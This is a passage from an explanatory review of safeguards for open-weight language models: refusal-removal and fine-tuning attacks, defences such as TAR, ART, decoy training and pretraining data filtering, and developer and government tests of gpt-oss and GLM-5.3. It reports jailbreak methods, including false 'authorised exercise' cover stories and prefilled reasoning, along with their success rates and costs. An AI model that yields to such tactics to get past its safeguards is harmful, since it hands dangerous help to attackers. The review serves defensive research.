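It is also hard to tell whether larger models are easier to break. With SEAM, attack success on BeaverTails was 38 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters, 41 percent for one with 3 billion and 73 percent for the one with 8 billion. But the largest model had 96 variants and the smallest only 48, so the attack on the largest had more chances to succeed. Elsewhere, the paper gives 43 or 23 percent for the smallest model.

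Kuo and colleagues also tried supplying the first words of a compliant reply. This was far less effective on the 8-billion-parameter models, raising attack success to 20 percent without a defence, 6 percent with SEAM and 9 percent with TAR. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues for testing such attacks as well as harmful fine-tuning, because people who run their own copies can manipulate a model's prompts or internal activity without changing its weights.

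### Training against refusal removal

Kuo and colleagues' own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), borrows TAR's idea of rehearsing attacks during training and applies it to refusal removal. The program makes a temporary copy of the model and suppresses the copy's refusal signal, using the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the original weights to make those answers less likely in the edited copy. A separate term in the training objective preserves the unedited model's refusals. Developers can add ART to a model that already has another defence.

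On a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ART cut the success of refusal removal on BeaverTails from 93 to 49 percent. With SEAM already in place it cut it from 80 to 64 percent, and with TAR from 76 to 55 percent. The researchers also compared refusal removal with harmful fine-tuning on the larger Llama model:

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success of fine-tuning | Success of refusal removal |
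|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART had no effect on fine-tuning attacks, and TAR helped more against fine-tuning than against refusal removal. Each defence mostly resisted the kind of attack it was trained against. Combining the two worked best overall, but fine-tuning still succeeded 43 percent of the time and refusal removal 67 percent. The fine-tuning test was fairly mild, since only a tenth of the training data was harmful. RepNoise barely helped against it, with attacks succeeding 75.8 percent of the time.

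Refusal removal succeeded against TAR 83 percent of the time in this table, compared with 26 percent in the earlier one. Both results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and BeaverTails, but the researchers used a different grader and selection of requests. TAR's advantage over the undefended model shrank from 59 percentage points to 16. Comparisons within one table are reasonably safe because every model faced the same test, but a figure taken out of its table is little guide to how secure a model is.

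### The cost in ordinary usefulness

Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a developer could make any model tamper-resistant by filling its weights with noise, but the model would be useless. TAR lowered accuracy on general knowledge questions outside the suppressed subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The version designed to preserve refusals scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of conversation, down from 8.1. Qi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks and found that TAR made the model notably less useful. They also found that the TAR model answered some harmful requests that the original would have refused.

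Kuo and colleagues measured larger losses. The undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.0 percent on MMLU, compared with 63.0 percent for the SEAM version and 47.4 percent for the TAR version. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.1 percent to 2.6 percent with SEAM and 2.4 percent with TAR. On the small Gemma model, ART alone raised these refusals from zero to 11 percent, but adding it to TAR lowered them from 13.5 to 5 percent.

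The loss of general ability also makes TAR's resistance harder to interpret. A model that has lost 20 points on MMLU may fail to give harmful answers partly because it has become worse at answering questions. Refusal removal damaged the TAR model further, lowering its score for following ordinary instructions from 28.9 to 21.6, while the undefended and SEAM models improved slightly on the same measure. The study doesn't separate the effects of the safeguard and the damage. Either way, a 20-point loss is a large sacrifice for a developer whose competitors publish undefended models.

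### Letting the attack succeed and spoiling the answers

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026), who works at Microsoft, starts from the failure of these defences. He cites research in which tailored fine-tuning defeated a whole class of them. He therefore assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing refusal, and tries to make the resulting copy untrustworthy. The released model refuses harmful requests as usual. Once someone removes the refusals, it answers dangerous requests fluently but often gets something essential wrong.

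The first stage of training minimises the sum of three terms:

L = L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 × L_drift

L_decoy is low when the model gives a prepared false answer during simulated refusal removal. The other two terms apply to the model without the simulation. L_refuse is low when the model repeats its original refusals, and L_drift is low when its responses to harmless requests match the original model's. In a second stage, Russinovich repeatedly attacked the model, collected its answers and trained it to prefer flawed answers to those that would have worked.

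Training can tie a behaviour to the removal of a model's refusals. In a harmless experiment, Russinovich trained models to produce a fixed marker phrase. When the training took place under simulated refusal removal, the phrase appeared in 0.55 percent of responses before a real attack and 99.98 percent after it. With ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78.31 percent of responses before the attack and 0.14 percent after it.

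The full method met criteria set in advance on seven of eight models, and those seven had 14 to 122 billion parameters. After refusal removal, 51 to 90 percent of their answers to chemical and biological requests contained a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. Undefended models make such mistakes too, so the increase is more informative than the total. The method raised the rate from about 2 to 86 percent for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 45 to 73 percent for gpt-oss-20b. The model that did not meet the criteria, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen, went from 14 to 20 percent.

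An AI grader produced these figures. A human expert who checked a sample confirmed 86 percent of the flaws the grader identified but also found many it had missed, including in answers from undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halved the estimated benefit, though it stayed positive. Ordinary measures of attack success would not show the benefit at all, because a grader that checks only for compliance would count nearly every attack on these models as a success.

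The protection depends heavily on what else the attacker knows. Between 10 and 49 percent of answers had no fatal flaw, and comparing many answers to the same request sometimes revealed the correct information. Comparing 64 answers per request recovered a complete working procedure for 8.3 percent of test requests on a 14-billion-parameter model and 62.5 percent on a 27-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning the smaller model on hazardous information from another source cut its rate of fatal flaws from 83 to 30 percent. The safeguard therefore creates little extra work for an attacker who has a good alternative source.

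The method also works only for a model's first release, because an attacker can instead use any undefended version the developer has already published. The method has no effect on jailbreaks, because the model is meant to behave normally until someone alters it.

Deliberately false answers carry their own risks, because a procedure that fails can still be dangerous. In one audit, 6.9 percent of the defended models' answers were potentially more hazardous than correct ones would have been, compared with 1.3 percent for the undefended models' natural mistakes. The errors can also spread to harmless work. Even before any attack, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values in ordinary laboratory protocols about five percentage points more often than the original model.

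Altered copies could also mislead people who are not attackers. A security researcher, or someone who downloads a copy without knowing its history, could act on a confident falsehood that the original developer put there on purpose. Someone could also use the same training method to hide misleading behaviour in a model for their own ends. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models. He writes that a release would need a clear warning that altered copies may confidently state falsehoods, and stronger checks on the false answers than the study achieved.

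## Experiments with dangerous knowledge left out of training

Unlike refusal training and the defences built on it, training-data filtering keeps the model from ever learning the dangerous subject. A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb, for example, is unlikely to help a bomb-maker even if it never refuses, writes Kyle O'Brien, a researcher who has run filtering experiments, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*.

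Removing refusals from a model trained without dangerous knowledge should help an attacker little, because the edit adds no facts. Fine-tuning is the more serious threat, since an attacker can use it to teach the model the missing subject. The value of filtering therefore depends on how much data and computing power this teaching requires.

### How a filter works

A filter scores each document by how likely it is to contain unwanted material, and the developer discards those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless science.

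In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter for text related to biological weapons. A simple program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist and passed the over 90 percent that contained fewer than two. A small AI classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, could then judge the rest. According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary from the research group behind the project, the blocklist had about 6,000 terms and the collection had over 400 million documents. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

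In the data for the last stage of training, the blocklist flagged 9.36 percent of documents, but the classifier rejected only 4.96 percent. It classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they discarded every document the blocklist flagged. For a third, they did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion they kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared. The models had the same design and amount of training text, so any large difference in their knowledge came from the filtering.

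The researchers measured biological knowledge with the WMDP questions used in the safety-gap study. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder test of 1,076 questions, in which they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer.

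The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Filtering outperformed the post-hoc methods once the researchers tampered with the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-hoc defences, which typically fail within several hundred steps. The comparison did not include TAR, which O'Brien and colleagues considered too expensive and delicate to run.

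Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not make the filtered models any better at biology. Harmless data had restored much of the suppressed knowledge in models protected with TAR and RepNoise, so the filtered models' failure to improve is good evidence that they lacked that knowledge.

The researchers also tried adding false biology to the filtered models' training data, but this slowed later attacks slightly at best and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

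These results come from fairly weak models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original WMDP biology questions, and they did not train any of the models for chat. The questions test facts, but helping with a weapon would also take planning and practical skill.

### Tests in larger and smaller models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss elsewhere. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because the model lost a third of its margin over guessing. The absolute drop was 2.9 points, in a model that knew little to begin with. They did not test fine-tuning attacks.

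Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, asked whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some had whole documents removed, while others lost only the medical words and phrases within documents. The researchers then worked out how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

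slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to match it

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token filtering. Both slowdowns increased with model size. The largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not do noticeably worse in subjects unrelated to biology.

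*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters, with subjects that included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which any text can teach, while larger models learn more about specific subjects and so lose more when a subject is left out. This is encouraging for developers of large open-weight models, though the largest of these are hundreds of times bigger than any model in the experiments.

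### Teaching the subject back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone able to fine-tune for 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate from the reported running times that one such attack costs about $50, and that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

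Defenders reply that attackers would struggle to get the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on its documents and questions, and expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble than this harmless proxy. The documents alone cost less, since that figure includes the questions. It is unknown how well an attack would work with a smaller or lower-quality collection.

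In some fields, the data left out of training are already public. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, left viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins instead of writing text. The models had up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering selectively weakened their performance on viral proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing data restored its performance at a cost of $47 to $79.

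Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering alone could be even weaker. They trained a one-billion-parameter text model without medical documents, and it then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. That is far fewer than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different tests for when a model had caught up. A model can probably get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, without learning enough to answer questions.

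The two researchers then used some of the discarded documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text, adding one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. This had little effect on general performance. Undoing it took 2.09 million tokens of further training, about 20 times as many as undoing the filter, while undoing an unlearning method applied after training took only 150,000. The advantage over filtering grew with model size; in the smallest model, undoing the new method took only three times as many tokens as undoing the filter. Even so, training on 2 million tokens is a light attack.

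Rathi and Radford's results also varied widely with the kind of filter. In their largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing the same unlearning method, while undoing the strictest token filtering took 13 times as many. The tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* therefore doesn't apply to every filter or every post-hoc defence.

An adapter can also supply knowledge that was left out of training, at least on a small scale. Roland and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on subjects excluded from an 800-million-parameter model's pre-training. With the right adapter attached, the model did roughly as well on a subject as a model pre-trained on it. These adapters added as much as 10 percent to the size of the layers they modified, compared with 0.39 percent for a rank-16 example. Each subject had only about 40 million tokens of text, so a broader body of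 knowledge might not fit even in adapters of this size.

### A challenge to the explanation

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-examined the published *Deep Ignorance* models. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers yet respond differently to fine-tuning. The researchers changed each model's weights in a way that took little compute, left its answers the same and added no knowledge, and then fine-tuned it for 293 steps.

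| Model | Accuracy on training material | Accuracy on held-out material |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the change | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The filtered model could be made to learn its training material as fast as the unfiltered one, and the unfiltered model could be made to look resistant without removing any of its training data. Some of the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore have come from how the weights happened to be stored. The held-out scores are the better guide to usable knowledge, and on those the filtered model remained six points behind. That gap is uncertain because each model had only three runs, and scores varied by several points between runs.

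Rosati and colleagues also show mathematically why missing knowledge need not be slow to learn. Take a model with a single weight, a, that answers a × x when the right answer is x. Its error is:

error = ½ × (a − 1)²

If x is always 1 or −1 and a starts at 0, the model's answers contain no information about the right ones. Yet one full-sized training step moves a from 0 to 1 and eliminates the error, because the model already had everything it needed except the last connection. A language model trained on a lot of ordinary biology may be in a similar position, though much less well prepared. The paper presents this as a limit on what developers can guarantee, but says filtering may still slow attacks.

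### Safety pretraining under refusal removal

Developers can also change how pre-training presents harmful material, without trying to keep the model from learning about it. The Safety Pretraining project did this with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and published versions with different combinations of these changes. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) applied refusal removal to seven versions of SmolLM2, including the standard one, and to GLM-4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3. The study tested each of the ten originals and ten altered copies on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

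| SmolLM2 training data | Effect of refusal removal on harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Standard model | Refusals dropped sharply |
| Unsorted mixture | Refusals fell |
| Safe documents only | Refusals fell |
| Safe documents and rephrased unsafe ones | High refusal at first, much of it lost |
| The same, with labels marking harmful text | Small change |
| The same rephrased data, with example refusals | Attack weakened |
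| All of these ingredients | Smallest change, most requests still refused |

Rephrasing turned unsafe passages into educational or cautionary ones. It produced the version that refused more harmful requests than any other before the attack, but the labels seem to have made the difference afterwards. Agnihotri and colleagues think combining methods spreads the signs of harm more widely inside the model, which leaves less for a single edit to remove. They also call refusal-only training fragile, but every version they list with example refusals also had rephrased data, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the refusals.

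Of the three other models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and Qwen3 lost none. The researchers used one standard form of the edit throughout, but Kuo and colleagues' tests on SEAM showed that one variant can fail where others succeed. The results for Qwen3 and the best SmolLM2 version may therefore not hold against someone who tries several variants.

The scoring was sounder than in many such studies. ChatGPT-5's verdicts correlated at about 0.98 with people's verdicts on a sample of ten requests put to all 20 models. But the judges recorded only whether a model refused, so the study doesn't show whether the copies gave useful answers.

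Removing unsafe documents did not by itself protect refusals here, although it worked against biological knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove technical facts because they are precise and come from a small share of documents. A model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests almost anywhere, they argue, because neither needs special knowledge. When they tested models from the Safety Pretraining project, filtering did not consistently improve resistance to fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

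### Limits and the defenders' replies

To test how well filtered models use knowledge supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of an AI model and paired each with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well on these questions. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The researchers argue that the model adds little, because a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model. That argument is persuasive for a single textbook fact, but less so for an AI agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

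Other abilities serve both good and bad ends. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, and a developer cannot filter out that skill without making the model worse at programming. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible when abilities overlap this much. Their own tests removed cybersecurity papers and one rare programming language, which is much narrower than the ability to code. Filtering out one subject can also make a model worse at neighbouring ones. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, their largest model's error rose by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology and 0.03 on general subjects.

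Roland and colleagues give each sensitive subject its own removable module during pre-training. A developer could keep the virology module for approved scientists and delete it before publishing the weights. The method needs one training run instead of a separate run for each combination of subjects, and its results came close to those of filtering.

Modules also cope better than filters with labelling mistakes. When half the data had no labels, a filtered model learned a forbidden subject as well as an ordinary model that had done 85 percent of its training, while the modular version learned it only as well as one that had done 60 percent. Filters also make errors that are hard to foresee. The classifier that did best in Chen and colleagues' trials on artificial documents slightly raised scores on weapons questions when they added it to the real filter. Rathi and Radford found that a stricter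 threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, though it also removes more harmless text.

A model ignorant of a subject might also fail to recognise questions it should decline. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models with the strictest token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. Document filtering worked badly, and those models refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

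Filtering can't be applied to an existing model. Its developer would have to train a new one from scratch, and the old weights would remain in circulation. As with tamper-resistant training, the protection is limited by how hard it is to get the same ability from another model. The case for filtering therefore depends on applying it to future models that would otherwise know more than any published so far, and on enough developers doing so. Many developers say they filter, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading ones had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

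## Tests of released models by developers and government institutes

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can make its own uncensored copy to measure how capable an attacker could make the model. The developer removes the refusals, trains the copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, and then runs the tests it would use to judge whether a closed model was safe to offer. When OpenAI ran this kind of worst-case test in 2025, other developers were mostly reporting how often their unaltered open-weight models refused unsafe requests.

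### OpenAI's altered versions of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could collect specialist data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods to estimate what the most skilled attacker could do. Most academic studies of tampering use public tools and far smaller budgets.

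The researchers first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, stayed about the same. They also trained one copy, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology. They trained another to be as good as possible at cybersecurity, using 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

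The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a level of risk defined in its safety rules. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. An altered gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would therefore probably be below High too. For the biology tests, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, so that the tests would measure both models' knowledge.

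On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On these, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

One of OpenAI's tests, which asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why the alteration was necessary. The version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused, while the altered copy scored above the researchers' estimate of about 20 percent for human experts. On finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where refusals were rare, the altered copy still scored below experts.

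Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results there, and the extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. Every version scored below o3 on those challenges. On the hardest tests, which simulate attacks on small networks, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints. The models failed mostly because of general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges.

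The study also included a small check on data filtering. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pre-training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. With refusals removed, the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. This is compatible with the results of *Deep Ignorance*, which tried to remove all the relevant text instead of half of it. The check suggests that a developer's claim to have filtered its data means little unless someone measures what the model still knows.

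### What the release decision assumed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It also reports that an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

The first finding assumes that OpenAI's attack came close to the best possible one. Even a leading laboratory's highest score is only a lower bound on what somebody else might reach. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were fairly small, their software for running the model as an agent was simple, and they did not try adding back the documents that had been filtered out. Most of their tests were also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

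The second finding is about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. The researchers did not alter the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the case that it added little risk.

A series of developers can each pass a test of marginal risk while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose a new model passes if it scores at most 3 points above the best existing open-weight model on some dangerous ability. After ten releases the best score could be 30 points higher, even though every release passed. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. They also expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if abilities kept growing at a similar pace.

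OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio's results give some outside support for the biology findings. A larger limitation is that the worst-case test covered only gpt-oss, judged by the standard of mid-2025, so regulators can't use its conclusion to assess the next release.

### CAISI and the lower bound for GLM-5.2

Government institutes can do similar work on models they didn't develop, usually after the weights are public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face after its release in June 2026 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

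GLM-5.2's refusal rate depended heavily on the kind of request, so a test that used only one kind could have made the model look either well guarded or completely unguarded. It refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious cybersecurity requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. It never refused on ten CAISI tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step but had no openly malicious purpose. It also refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber tasks.

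In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. It tested the US models with their providers' filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, since users would get them that way. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to what users can get, but it doesn't isolate the quality of each developer's refusal training.

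All of these attacks used prompts. CAISI did not test any copy with its refusals removed, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. The gap between this bound and the worst case varies by subject. The model already complied every time on the step-by-step cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could hardly have made it more willing. It still declined some biology requests, and an altered copy would probably have answered many of those.

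ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. With their outer safeguards switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent. On difficult science questions, the three models scored 91.4, 92.9 and 95.5 percent. In mid-2026 the best open-weight model was therefore nearly level with the leading closed models on general science but well behind them at exploiting software flaws.

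### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become better at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai's documentation, the ability developed faster than expected. Both accounts could be true if the training worked better than Z.ai had planned.

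During the delay, selected security partners could use the model under controlled conditions while Z.ai tested it and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that the company planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release. He took the delay as a sign that risk management for open-weight models in China was becoming more sophisticated.

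The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. After that, Z.ai could verify users of its own service but not people running their own copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

A delay of this kind can still be useful because it gives partners time to find and repair flaws before everybody has the same tool. Those repairs remain in place even if someone removes the model's refusals. The delay also lets the developer run a worst-case test while it can still decide against release. The risk framework that Z.ai co-wrote with Tse and colleagues already treated prompt tests as only a lower bound.

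### What Anthropic found

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a month after the model's weights came out. They report that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's report, describes three techniques for getting GLM-5.3 to comply. The model complied 64 percent of the time when the researchers told it that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and 92 percent when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning as if it had already decided to help. A copy with refusal removed complied every time. The researchers ran each variant 50 times, so the 64 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points either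 way, but the difference between the first technique and the last is too large to be due to chance.

The 92 percent fits what Qi and colleagues found when they supplied the first words of a much smaller model's replies.

Vonk reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of GPU time, worth roughly $4,400, to alter the model. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in this work would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The original GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests, and the altered copy refused between 2 and 12 percent. The 100 percent compliance in the simulated attacks comes from a different test.

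In 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove refusal from a model with 70 billion parameters. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion. The methods differed, so the two costs don't show how the price rises with size. They help fill a gap in the research, since most before-and-after studies of refusal removal used models with 72 billion parameters or fewer. Altering the much larger model cost more, but still far less than the seven-figure budget OpenAI had assumed for its attacker.

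There is less evidence on how much ability the altered GLM-5.3 retained. Vonk reports that it did no worse than the original on science questions, which rules out severe damage. But removing refusals has sometimes lowered other models' scores on long reasoning tasks, and Zabihi and Pelaseyed got mixed results from an altered copy of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. The altered GLM-5.3 might therefore be somewhat worse than the original at long cybersecurity tasks, even if its scientific knowledge is intact.

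### How able GLM-5.3 is

Several organisations have measured the original model on ExploitBench, with results that look contradictory.

| Tester | What counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Developer's own score | 54.4 | GLM-5.2: 24.4 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks only, counting every attempt | 12.2% | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.7% |

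Anthropic reports 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Its scoring is much stricter than CAISI's, which explains most of the gap between 12 and 61 percent. Published scores for open-weight models are comparable only if the testers counted the same thing.

Anthropic's and CAISI's findings on how close GLM-5.3 is to the best US models agree quite well, although they seem to conflict. Anthropic stresses that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. CAISI calls GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but, by Vonk's account, places it about four months behind the US frontier. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and by September CAISI had stronger US models to compare it with.

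The security company Irregular tested the officially released version of GLM-5.3 too. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of 13 simulated attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. This is further evidence that even unaltered models rarely refuse test tasks that don't mention a malicious purpose.

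In separate tests of finding flaws in open-source programs, Irregular also found that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs examined. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. A model may therefore do worse on private or recent software than its scores on public code suggest. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

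### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk, who often argues for running models privately, notes that Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. He thinks Anthropic's concern may be both genuine and commercially convenient.

Anthropic's testers couldn't use two of the three techniques on Claude, because customers who use it through Anthropic's service can't edit its weights or write the start of its reasoning. Only the false claim of an authorised exercise allowed a direct comparison of the two models, and Claude refused. The result therefore supports the view that keeping weights private prevents some attacks, but it gives no reason to think that Claude would still refuse if someone stole its weights.

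Fasano and colleagues also write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". Vonk objects that they leave out the two-week delay. The model did have some safeguards, since it refused most openly harmful requests, but users could often get past them with a false cover story, which takes no technical skill. The criticism is fair on that point. If it also refers to refusal removal, it applies to practically every open-weight model that researchers have tested, including those from US companies.

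CAISI, which has no product to sell, supports Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3's ability. The figures for refusal rates and the cost of altering the model come only from Anthropic. They are plausible because academic groups have reported similar drops in refusal for years, and because another team could check them by repeating the work on the public weights.

Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders. Trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Vonk describes an Anthropic researcher using GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a popular browser, which Anthropic then reported to the browser's maintainers. Open-weight models let defenders do this work even if they can't join a restricted programme or can't send confidential code to an outside company. Hardware is still a barrier. Vonk notes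 that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre machines, though anyone can rent them.

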